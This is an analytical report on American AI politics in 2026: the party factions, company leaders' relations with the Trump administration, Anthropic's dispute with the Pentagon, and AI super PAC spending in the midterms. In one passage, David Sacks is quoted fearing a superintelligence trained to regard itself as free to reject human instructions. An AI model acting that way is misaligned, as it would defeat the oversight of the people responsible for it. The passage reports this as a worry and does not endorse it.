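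A company's warning about AI can be true even if the company is insincere or profits from giving it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now leads an advocacy group, thinks AI could help cause a nuclear war or a catastrophe with biological weapons. He also told the AP that the companies' talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's will to act.

The same is true of Huang's argument about Huawei. The strongest evidence against it is that Beijing restricts Nvidia's chips, not that Nvidia would profit from selling them in China.

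## Political factions on AI and the leaders who side with them

Both American parties are split over AI. Republicans include the industry's strongest supporters and some of its angriest critics. Democrats range from those who want a permanent ban on superintelligence to those who want safety rules that companies can accept. Six factions, three on each side, do most of the arguing. They overlap, and many members of Congress belong to none of them.

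### The tech right

The tech right expects AI to bring cures, growth and military strength, and thinks rules will mostly delay them. It wants heavy investment in data centres and federal preemption of state AI laws, meaning that federal policy would override them, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. Its best-known spokesmen are Andreessen and Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-hosts the *All-In* podcast. Sacks left his post as Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser in March 2026, according to *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts partisan commentary. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*.

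In May 2025 Sacks said it was legitimate to worry that superintelligence might grow beyond human control, but that people were hyping the worry far beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him on his biggest fear, that a company will train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species with moral status, free to reject human instructions. Suleyman has much the same worry, but he wants enforceable standards, while Sacks said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that safety was up to developers and that the alarm was "becoming a panic".

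Huang is the company leader closest to this faction. He denies the risk of extinction, sees no need for new rules and wants to sell chips to China, as Sacks does. Huang and Sacks agree less with the rest of the faction about open models. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom The American Conservative calls probably the faction's most eloquent spokesman, attacked Kimi K3 the same month Huang campaigned for open models.

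### The China hawks

China hawks judge AI policy by how it affects China's power. Most say little about extinction. They fear a Chinese lead in AI, which Treasury Secretary Bessent thinks would make everything else irrelevant. Hawks tend to want strict rules on what Americans sell to China or buy from it. Secretary of State Rubio, for example, defends controls on chipmaking equipment. They may support or oppose a domestic safety law, depending on whether they expect it to slow American companies.

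Neither Bessent nor Rubio clearly represents one faction. Bessent reportedly disagreed with Lutnick over chip exports, but he also led much of the public diplomacy with Beijing on AI safety. Both men serve a president who approved sales of the H200, and cabinet members can't easily attack that decision in public. Members of Congress are freer to do so. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* reports that longtime hawks in both parties scrutinised Huang and Lutnick's push for looser restrictions on chip sales.

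Amodei is the AI company leader closest to the hawks on chip controls, and he would restrict chip exports to China more than the administration does. Hawks who think the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others want the controls so that the United States wins the race. Amodei also wants the United States to be ahead of China, but he would use some of that lead to develop AI more slowly, and he would offer Beijing an agreement.

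### The populist right

The populist right consists of nationalist and religious conservatives who distrust large technology companies. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, speaks for it on his *War Room* podcast. Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee also speak for it. In 2025 this faction helped defeat a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

Its complaints are much broader than those of AI safety researchers. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, describes fears about chatbots that harm children, about unemployment, and about mankind's place in creation. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that advocates caution, told Woolf that mankind's place in creation was the central issue for the right. Many evangelicals believe that God made humans in his image and that nothing should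 supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called trying to build something greater than the human mind one of the "most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake. Bannon warns of "technofeudalism", in which rich technology companies rule over ordinary Americans.

Some of these people also take existential risk seriously. Bannon signed the October 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence. Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in 2025 that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems for government testing before release. Hawley is also a hawk, and proposed another bill that year to cut off AI trade and joint research with China.

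Amodei's stated positions on testing, chips and the ten-year ban on state AI laws match Hawley's. But Amodei hopes to build AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, provided it is safe. Allen would object to such an AI even if it were safe. Not all religious conservatives go that far. The Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly".

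### The Democratic factions

Progressive Democrats and their allies want to stop the most dangerous AI work. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Freedom Bunker reported that Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for an agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown.

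An American ban would not remove the danger if China went on to build superintelligence, so progressives need Beijing's cooperation even more than Amodei does. Some of them are also hawkish about chips. HeadTopics' *Blue wave puts AI companies in the regulatory crosshairs* reported in November that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who was likely to chair the Senate Banking Committee from January, had been demanding that Huang answer questions in Congress. No company leader sides with this faction. Amodei comes closest to its view of the danger, but the ban would end the work Anthropic was founded to do.

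Business-friendly moderates want laws that reduce AI's risks without driving the industry away. Sam Liccardo, whose California district covers the heart of Silicon Valley, told HeadTopics that it was "imperative" for Democrats to concentrate on passing laws rather than on stirring up an outcry. Mark Warner, who has called for safety standards, is also in this group. Like the populists, moderates tend to want China to have less access to advanced technology, but they are more comfortable with large American companies. Nadella's views are probably the closest to theirs, since he wants evaluators and outside oversight. He and the moderates could disagree over liability and limits on data centres, because Microsoft would bear some of the cost of both.

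A third group of Democrats wrote the state safety laws. Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, and the governor signed it in September 2025. Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly. Both then entered races for the US House. Their laws explicitly address catastrophic risk and require the largest developers to publish safety procedures and report serious incidents. China policy is marginal to this group's work because states don't control chip exports, though opponents cite the race with China to argue against its laws. Amodei is the group's closest ally among the leaders, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. He and the group may disagree about preemption, because a weak federal law could override a stronger state one.

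| Faction | Existential risk | China | Rules at home | Closest leader | Where agreement breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech right (Andreessen, Sacks) | Exaggerated | Win the race; split over chip sales | Few, with state laws overridden | Huang | Open models |
| China hawks (Bessent, Rubio) | Secondary to a Chinese lead | Withhold technology | Depends on the effect on the race | Amodei | Pacing |
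| Populist right (Bannon, Hawley, Blackburn) | Serious for some; also jobs, children and faith | Mostly hawkish | Strict, with states free to act | Amodei | Whether to build superhuman AI at all |
| Progressives (Sanders, Casar) | Grave enough for a ban | Need Beijing's cooperation; some are hawkish on chips | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI | None | Any plan that lets development continue |
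| Moderate Democrats (Liccardo, Warner) | Real, but often overstated | Fairly hawkish | National standards | Nadella | Liability, data centres |
| Authors of state laws (Wiener, Bores) | A reason for laws now | Marginal to their work | Disclosure and incident reports | Amodei | Preemption |

### Two other accounts of the right

The American Conservative also counts three camps on the right but draws the lines differently. Its skeptics are the populists and some more conventional Republicans, such as Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. Its techno-optimists are the tech right. The third and largest camp contains most elected Republicans, who favour business, dislike regulation and have few firm views about AI. This camp usually votes with the optimists but makes minor concessions, such as asking data centres to pay extra for electricity.

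This account doesn't treat China hawks as a separate camp because chip exports divide the other camps. Sacks and Huang want to sell chips to China, while the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, two think tanks with hawkish views on China, are friendly to AI but oppose the sales. This grouping is probably better for predicting votes in Congress, since the uncommitted Republicans decide them. It is less useful for placing company leaders, because treating the hawks as one side of a dispute among AI optimists makes it easy to miss that Amodei agrees with them.

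Leicht, in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, looks at ideas instead of people. He wrote soon after the Trump administration abandoned Biden's diffusion rule, and he noticed that both governments had justified opposite policies as ways to win the AI race. He distinguishes four things that winning might mean:

- **Military:** the government takes over frontier development and gains decisive superiority.
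- **Diplomatic:** companies stay private, but Washington uses control of the technology to get concessions.
- **Economic:** American companies sell as much as they can, wherever they can.
- **Cultural:** American models become so cheap and common that most of the world runs on them.

People who all want to beat China disagree about what to sell it because they define winning differently. Selling H200s to Alibaba counts as winning under the economic definition but as losing under the diplomatic one. Leicht thinks Sacks means winning economically, while Andreessen and Zuckerberg mean winning culturally. The hawks best fit the diplomatic definition. Amodei does too, though his hope of a lasting lead from self-improving AI partly fits the military one.

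Leicht also thought AI policy was easier for the left, which already favoured regulation and distrusted large technology companies. This view is less convincing now than it was in 2025, because Casar and Liccardo both want legislation, but Casar would ban technology that some of Liccardo's constituents are trying to build.

### Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration

Anthropic agrees with the hawks on chips and with many populists and Democrats on testing, but it became the administration's main opponent in the industry.

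The dispute between Sacks and Anthropic began over regulation. In May 2025 Sacks accused Amodei of turning legitimate concerns into sensational headlines and said there was "an agenda here that people should be concerned about", Freedom Bunker reported. Over the next few months Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state laws and endorsed SB 53. That October Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. Amodei answered that Anthropic agreed with the administration on most of its AI policy and had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

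The contract soon became a bigger problem than the lobbying. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on ruling out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Talks collapsed that winter, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting. In late February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries, even though Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned customers everywhere.

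OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman said the agreement upheld limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to those Anthropic had wanted, though critics doubted the wording was as strict. In an internal message that leaked days later, Amodei told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it hadn't donated to Trump or praised him as others had. He apologised for the tone of the message.

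Two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motives for its two separate designations of Anthropic. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that one violated the First Amendment because it came from "a desire to make a public example" of the company. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, finding "ample support" for the claim that the restrictions built into Claude posed a security risk.

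Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defends the designation by saying that the department's suppliers build weapons, so a model they aren't allowed to use for weapons is a risk to them. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a weaker one for labeling Anthropic a danger, since a weapons maker could read Claude's terms and choose another model. The military also kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks failed, which suggests it found the model useful and reliable enough for war. However, that dependence could also worry an official who thought Anthropic might withdraw its help.

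The dispute then spread to the Commerce Department. On 12 June a directive from Lutnick's office cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Freedom Bunker reported that the company says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. The administration opposes regulation, but its directive took the models off the market faster than any of the testing laws under discussion would have.

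Relations seemed to improve over the summer. On 2 September Lutnick said that Anthropic was "back on the right side" with the administration (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*). Ten days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Trump responded with a series of posts. He called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax and the effort to limit it a "SICK conspiracy" (Business Standard, *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*). He also said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" (ITPro, *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*). But he conceded to Huang on the phone that "we have to be careful".

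By then Trump saw the subject as partisan. According to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*, he accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Sacks had already linked the issue to Democrats by describing a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Anthropic fit that description because Tarun Chhabra, who testified for it in the Senate, had worked in Biden's White House, and Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in 2024.

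Trump and Sacks make different accusations, however. Sacks thinks regulation would make Anthropic richer by crushing smaller rivals. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule could in theory hurt every developer and hurt start-ups most, but greed is a poor explanation for why Amodei would want a rule that would bankrupt Anthropic.

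*Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump and Amodei had their first one-on-one meeting over dinner on 27 September. Two days later Anthropic joined the other large companies in signing the White House accord. The truce was partial at best. In October Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that others might "disproportionately or selectively" target it for its views on safety, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). The day after the shares began trading in November, Michael said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk.

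On 30 November, after Amodei's second essay, Sacks raised regulatory capture again and published what he said were details of a bill that Anthropic's lobbyists were promoting. OhmyNews reports that the bill would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what the largest models use. An Nvidia H100 chip manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so a run of that size would need about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but an expensive compulsory test might double its costs. Sacks also thinks that a start-up that adapts an open-weight model of this size would presumably inherit all the duties, which would be even harder to justify.

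People who want stronger rules have attacked Anthropic's lobbying too. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft from October. Common Dreams reports that the draft would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. If Bullock and Sacks mean the same bill, it would cover many companies but require little of them, so it would be unlikely to ruin competitors. It would also fall well short of what Amodei's essays propose. Amodei now says that states should be largely free to adopt stronger protections, so his position on the next bill will be a good test of whether Anthropic's policy follows his essays or its past lobbying.

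### Why Huang stayed close to Trump

Huang's position on chips should have made him vulnerable in an administration with hawks in senior posts, and the scandal that led to his resignation in November 2026 should have strengthened their case against him. He resigned after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman whom American officials suspected of spying for Beijing. The Chinese government denies that she was a spy. She had also run Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer under investigation, according to Expansión's *Trump dice que "no le importaría" que Jensen Huang volviera a liderar* (2026).

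Trump publicly asked Nvidia's board to rehire Huang, and Vance made the case to board members over the following weekend, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reported that officials also gave the company assurances. The board had rejected Huang's offer to return only days earlier, but it voted unanimously to reinstate him. Trump called him a "Great Patriot and National Treasure", according to Orton (2026), *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

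Friendship partly explains why Trump wanted Huang back, and money probably does too. Nvidia had lost more than $500 billion in market value since the scandal broke, and its shares rose by more than 31% on the day Huang returned. Basu lists a booming stock market and the construction of data centres among the things that attract Trump to AI, and Nvidia is central to both. The New Republic's *Trump Successfully Begs for Jensen Huang’s Return* suggests a more personal interest, because Trump's own stake in Nvidia has grown greatly in value. But the magazine is hostile to Trump, and a president who owned no shares might also have wanted to calm the market.

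Huang's friendship with Trump has done more to protect his job than to protect Nvidia's sales. In his statement welcoming Huang back, Trump also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into whether it had obeyed export controls. The administration still bars Blackwell sales to China, and it tightened its chip rules the same month. The hawks can therefore still win some arguments about chips even when they lose one about Huang.

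### How Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg kept their ties

Musk supports pacing but funds Republicans, even though Trump calls the danger a hoax. He spent more than $200 million in 2026 on Republican candidates for senator and governor in Texas, according to ميللر and موريس, in *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون*. He has other reasons to support the party, including immigration and his companies' dealings with the federal government. He is also building AI data centres and a chip factory in Texas, where the state government can help or obstruct him. His endorsement of pacing was brief and gave Trump little to be angry about. In November he signed an open letter asking Nvidia to bring Huang back.

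That September, Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and said more about it than Musk did. The week before, he had met Trump on the sidelines of the Republican convention in Dallas, Business Standard reported. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's main super PAC in 2025. OpenAI has also hired Jessica Schumer, daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, and Dan Driscoll, who had been Trump's army secretary until he reportedly fell out with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI назначи бившия военен министър на САЩ за съветник по националната сигурност* describes Driscoll's new job as promoting the responsible use of AI in national security.

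Zuckerberg had the most to repair in his relationship with Trump, because Facebook suspended Trump's account in January 2021. Meta paid $25 million in 2025 to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension. It later made Dina Powell McCormick, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, its president. She has spent a year lobbying officials on Meta's behalf, according to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*. Zuckerberg opposes an industry-wide slowdown, which makes him easier for Trump to like than Altman. But when Powell McCormick suggested building data centres abroad, Trump warned that the government would penalise companies that did so.

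### What predicts an alliance

Leicht observes that a company's standing with the administration often rises and falls with its chief executive's relationship with Trump. The table compares that explanation with several others.

| Leader | Thinks extinction fears are baseless? | Wants to sell AI chips to China? | Called for more oversight in September 2026? | Money and access | Relations with the administration |
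|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Yes | Yes | No | Personal friendship with Trump | Close |
| Zuckerberg | Largely | No | No | Legal settlement, well-connected lobbying | Good, with some friction |
| Musk | No | Not clear | Yes | Very large Republican donations | Good, after a break in 2025 |
| Altman | No | No (2025) | Yes | Meetings with Trump, Brockman's donations | Good |
| Amodei | No | No | Yes | No one-on-one meeting until September 2026 | Hostile, with truces |

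AI leaders' beliefs about existential risk poorly predict their political standing. Musk and Amodei give similar odds of disaster, and both called for pacing AI development, but only Amodei's company has had to fight the government in court. Leaders' views on China policy are no better a predictor. Zuckerberg and Amodei both want chip controls, while Huang, who opposes them, is Trump's friend. A leader's standing can also change for reasons unrelated to his views on AI. Musk and Trump fell out in June 2025 over the federal budget and later made up, without either changing his mind about AI. Trump had dinner with Amodei two weeks after Amodei's strongest call yet for a slowdown.

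A company's attitude to regulation better predicts how officials treat it. It explains why Sacks attacked Anthropic in 2025, when Altman opposed prior approval. It explains less about 2026, when OpenAI called for mandatory national rules but faced nothing like the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Altman may have benefited from his earlier opposition to prior approval.

A reputation for favouring the other party hurts leaders, but they can repair it. Zuckerberg's company had blocked Trump from its networks, which is worse than hiring people who worked for Biden. iDNES.cz's *Silicon Valley Trumpovy éry se drolí. Firmy plánují změnu strategie* describes how technology executives sat in places of honour at Trump's inauguration and helped pay for his White House ballroom. Amodei did not court Trump this way.

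An explanation based on money and access therefore fits all five cases, as Amodei's leaked message suggested. But five cases are very few, and Trump may instead spend more time with people who already agree with him. The Pentagon dispute was also about terms that the government wanted and Anthropic refused, and a donation might not have made up for that refusal. One dinner did not settle the matter either, since Michael repeated the accusation two months later.

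Other factions also judge leaders by more than their views. After the Republicans' defeat in November, Steinhauser said the party should distance itself from Musk, Huang and Sacks. Steinhauser wants AI developed cautiously, and Musk had endorsed pacing, but Steinhauser still counted him among the billionaires he blamed for losing the party votes. On the left, the commentator Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that society should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

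The companies seem to expect their political alliances to change with the party in power. Anthropic is starting a "presidential engagement" programme to advise candidates in both parties before the 2028 election (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*). Meta and the software company Palantir hired lobbyists with Democratic connections before the midterms. In June, Meta had announced a gift of smart glasses to blind veterans on Trump's birthday weekend. Soon after the Democrats won Congress, it invited guests including Maryland's Democratic governor and a Democratic senator to watch the veterans use them.

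## Voters, campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

Before the 2026 midterm elections, Brockman gave money to a network of super PACs that wanted light regulation of AI, and Amodei gave to a rival network that wanted stronger safeguards. Each network had one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats. Many of their ads hardly mentioned AI.

### The two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other investors. It wants a single set of federal rules in place of state laws, and said at its launch that it would oppose policies that stifle innovation or help China, Fortune (2025) reported. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to oppose critics and support allies in both parties. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a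 tracker that the writer Molly White builds from Federal Election Commission (FEC) records, the lead committee collects most of the money, which American Mission spends on Republicans and Think Big spends on Democrats. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First later that year to back candidates who want to regulate AI, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). Its Republican arm is Defending Our Values and its Democratic arm is Jobs and Democracy PAC. The parent organisation, Public First Action, is also a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret.

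A network with two arms can tell each party's voters what they want to hear. American Mission's first ad praised Chris Gober, a candidate in a Texas Republican primary, as a "Trump conservative". Gold reported that the ad promised investment in American technology to beat China but didn't mention AI directly. In Illinois, AI and crypto groups spent millions on Democratic primaries, and their ads mostly promised to fight Trump, according to AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026).

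The networks and their donors talked more openly about China and existential risk outside the ads. When Melissa Bean won an Illinois primary with Leading the Future's help, the network's strategist Josh Vlasto said she understood the need to stay ahead of China. He also looked forward to leaders who would put "innovation over doomerism". Anthropic, in a statement about its second gift to Public First Action, repeated its calls for the government to have the power to block dangerous models and for tighter chip controls (Anthropic, 2026). Both networks opposed progressives in Illinois who wanted heavier regulation, according to AP, so a vote against Leading the Future's candidate was not always a vote for Public First's.

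### What the leaders gave

| Donor | Amount | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | More than $445 million | About $224 million supported Republicans in Texas |
| Andreessen and Horowitz | $116 million together | Mainly Republicans; Leading the Future received $50 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million together | $25 million to Trump's super PAC, $25 million to Leading the Future |
| Meta | About $130 million | Its own committees, mainly for state races |
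| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First Action, but not for elections |
| Amodei | $1 million | Public First |

The total for Musk comes from NDTV Profit. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, gives the Texas figure and the totals for Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. Musk spent several times as much as either AI network, but he also supports pacing, so his donations to Republicans are weak evidence of his views on AI.

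Meta put $45 million into a committee to fight state AI bills and $65 million into two others, one for each party, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). It also set up a $20 million committee in California. By June these committees had spent only $1.9 million, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. A lawmaker who knew that Meta had the rest in reserve might still have hesitated to oppose it.

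Public First Action may use Anthropic's $40 million for policy work and public education but not to help or oppose a candidate. The gift can still help a campaign indirectly, because other donors' money no longer has to pay for the policy work. Amodei and other Anthropic employees also gave about $3.2 million of their own money to the network's super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Whatever Public First Action itself passed to the super PACs must have come from other donors, most of whom it hasn't named. This secrecy is awkward for a group that wants AI companies to disclose more, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised it.

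### Why the published totals differ

Super PACs report their donors to the FEC, but nonprofits generally don't, so the total a political network gives for itself can be far higher than the total in FEC records.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, according to the network | More than $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Raised by its super PACs, from FEC records | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
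| Spent, by the highest count | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent on federal candidates, from FEC records | $37.3 million | $23.3 million |

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports $140 million for Leading the Future, a total that includes affiliated groups such as Build American AI. The total may also include unpaid pledges, since NDTV Profit describes the money as "committed" and Brockman never paid his second $25 million.

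Public First's super PACs appear to have spent about $10 million more than they raised. Most of the difference came from the parent nonprofit, which had moved nearly $10 million to the Democratic arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that half of the parent's $80 million came from Anthropic, but this seems to combine figures from different dates. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gave that total in June, when Anthropic had donated only $20 million. Anthropic's second $20 million would have brought the total to at least $100 million and its share to 40% or less.

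The spending totals differ because the FEC-based figures cover only spending for or against candidates for Congress, while the higher ones can include state races, issue ads and gifts to other committees. Leading the Future spent 60% more than Public First by the FEC-based count, but Public First spent more by the highest count. Totals for the whole industry also depend on what is counted. Tech Oversight Project's *Election 2026* (2026) counted more than $237 million raised by June, using tax and other public records as well as FEC filings. Two months later, Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, cited a tally of only $107 million from White's tracker.

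### The Bores primary

In November 2025 Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, the state assemblyman behind New York's RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the US House and was far from the lead. Weigel reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025) that the attack helped his campaign. Bores said the donors sounded "terrified" of him.

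Think Big eventually spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, more than half of its total spending on federal candidates by the FEC-based count. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that all the groups that backed him because of his stance on AI safety spent a combined $19 million.

On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote. Lasher, a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on building data centres. He was the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

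Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but the seat went to another supporter of the law it had attacked him for, and the group didn't celebrate. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). The backlash probably did help Bores, but Calvin's comparison can't show how much, because Public First spent more on advertising in the same period than Leading the Future spent attacking him.

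Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly trying to send a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show that politicians who sponsored an AI law without consulting the industry would be attacked, and Public First wanted to show that they would be supported. Bores's defeat did not make either message convincing. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), published the day before the vote, argued that the crypto industry's methods don't work for AI. Weigel suggests this is because far more people worry about AI than about crypto. Few Americans own cryptocurrency or care how the government regulates it, so attacking a critic of crypto provokes little public anger.

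Leading the Future also lost a donor, partly because of the race. OpenAI's employees objected strongly to Brockman's support for the group after the Bores campaign, NDTV Profit reported, and in September he backed out of his second $25 million gift. Altman's endorsement of pacing that same month was probably another reason, since it made it harder for Brockman, as OpenAI's president, to fund attacks on people who wanted safety laws. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from it in October.

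### Why win rates mislead

By NDTV Profit's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed won, or 85%, with two races uncalled. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 of them won, or 59%. Leading the Future's higher win rate does not show that it was more effective, because some of its candidates might have won anyway.

Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance. On average it will win about 41 of the 48 races, as Leading the Future did, but lose six of the eight in which its money might have affected the result. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the two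 networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Backing a certain winner can still get a PAC a hearing with the new member. It also improves the PAC's win rate, as White (2026) points out in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. She found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Most of these super PACs' money came from the crypto industry, which spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, so her count can't be used to judge the AI networks.

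The next table covers only races where one or both AI networks had spent money. The first six were on White's list of competitive races, and Miller and colleagues call the seventh hotly contested. Some of the spending was in the primaries.

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Graham (R), $4.8 million | | Andrews (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | Buckhout (R), $509,000 | | Davis (D) |
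| Montana 1st | Flint (R), $590,000 | | The Democrat |
| Colorado 8th | | Against Evans (R), $600,000 | Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | | Ricketts (R), $263,000 | Ricketts (R) |
| Alabama 2nd | | Marques (R), $960,000 | Figures (D) |
| Florida 25th | Moskowitz (D), $300,000 | Singer (R), $857,000 | Moskowitz (D) |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races, and Public First's side won two of its four. These numbers are too small to show that either network was better at picking or helping candidates. Party explains the results better, since Democrats won six of the seven races, whichever network had supported or opposed them.

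Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham was already struggling when the network stepped in through American Mission and Building the Future, a new committee for candidates who support data centres. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Because Graham was in trouble before the network intervened, the result doesn't show that the money or her support for data centres caused her defeat.

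Campaign money is more likely to change the result of a primary, where voters can't just choose by party. Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman who narrowly beat a progressive challenger in March. But Jesse Jackson Jr. lost in Illinois even though Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent more than $1 million supporting him.

Candidates who win with a network's money may also disagree with it afterwards. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and says AI "could also destroy our kids".

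### What voters think about AI

Republican and Democratic voters are more alike on AI than their leaders are. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, about half of each party said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and about a tenth said they were more excited than concerned, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*. The question doesn't measure what people are concerned about, so someone who worries about cheating at school gives the same answer as someone who worries about extinction.

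In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll that dealt more directly with the future of humanity, 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 and 60% of Biden's voters thought AI could threaten humankind. Trump now calls that danger a hoax. A threat to humankind could mean something well short of extinction, though, and opinions may have changed since 2023.

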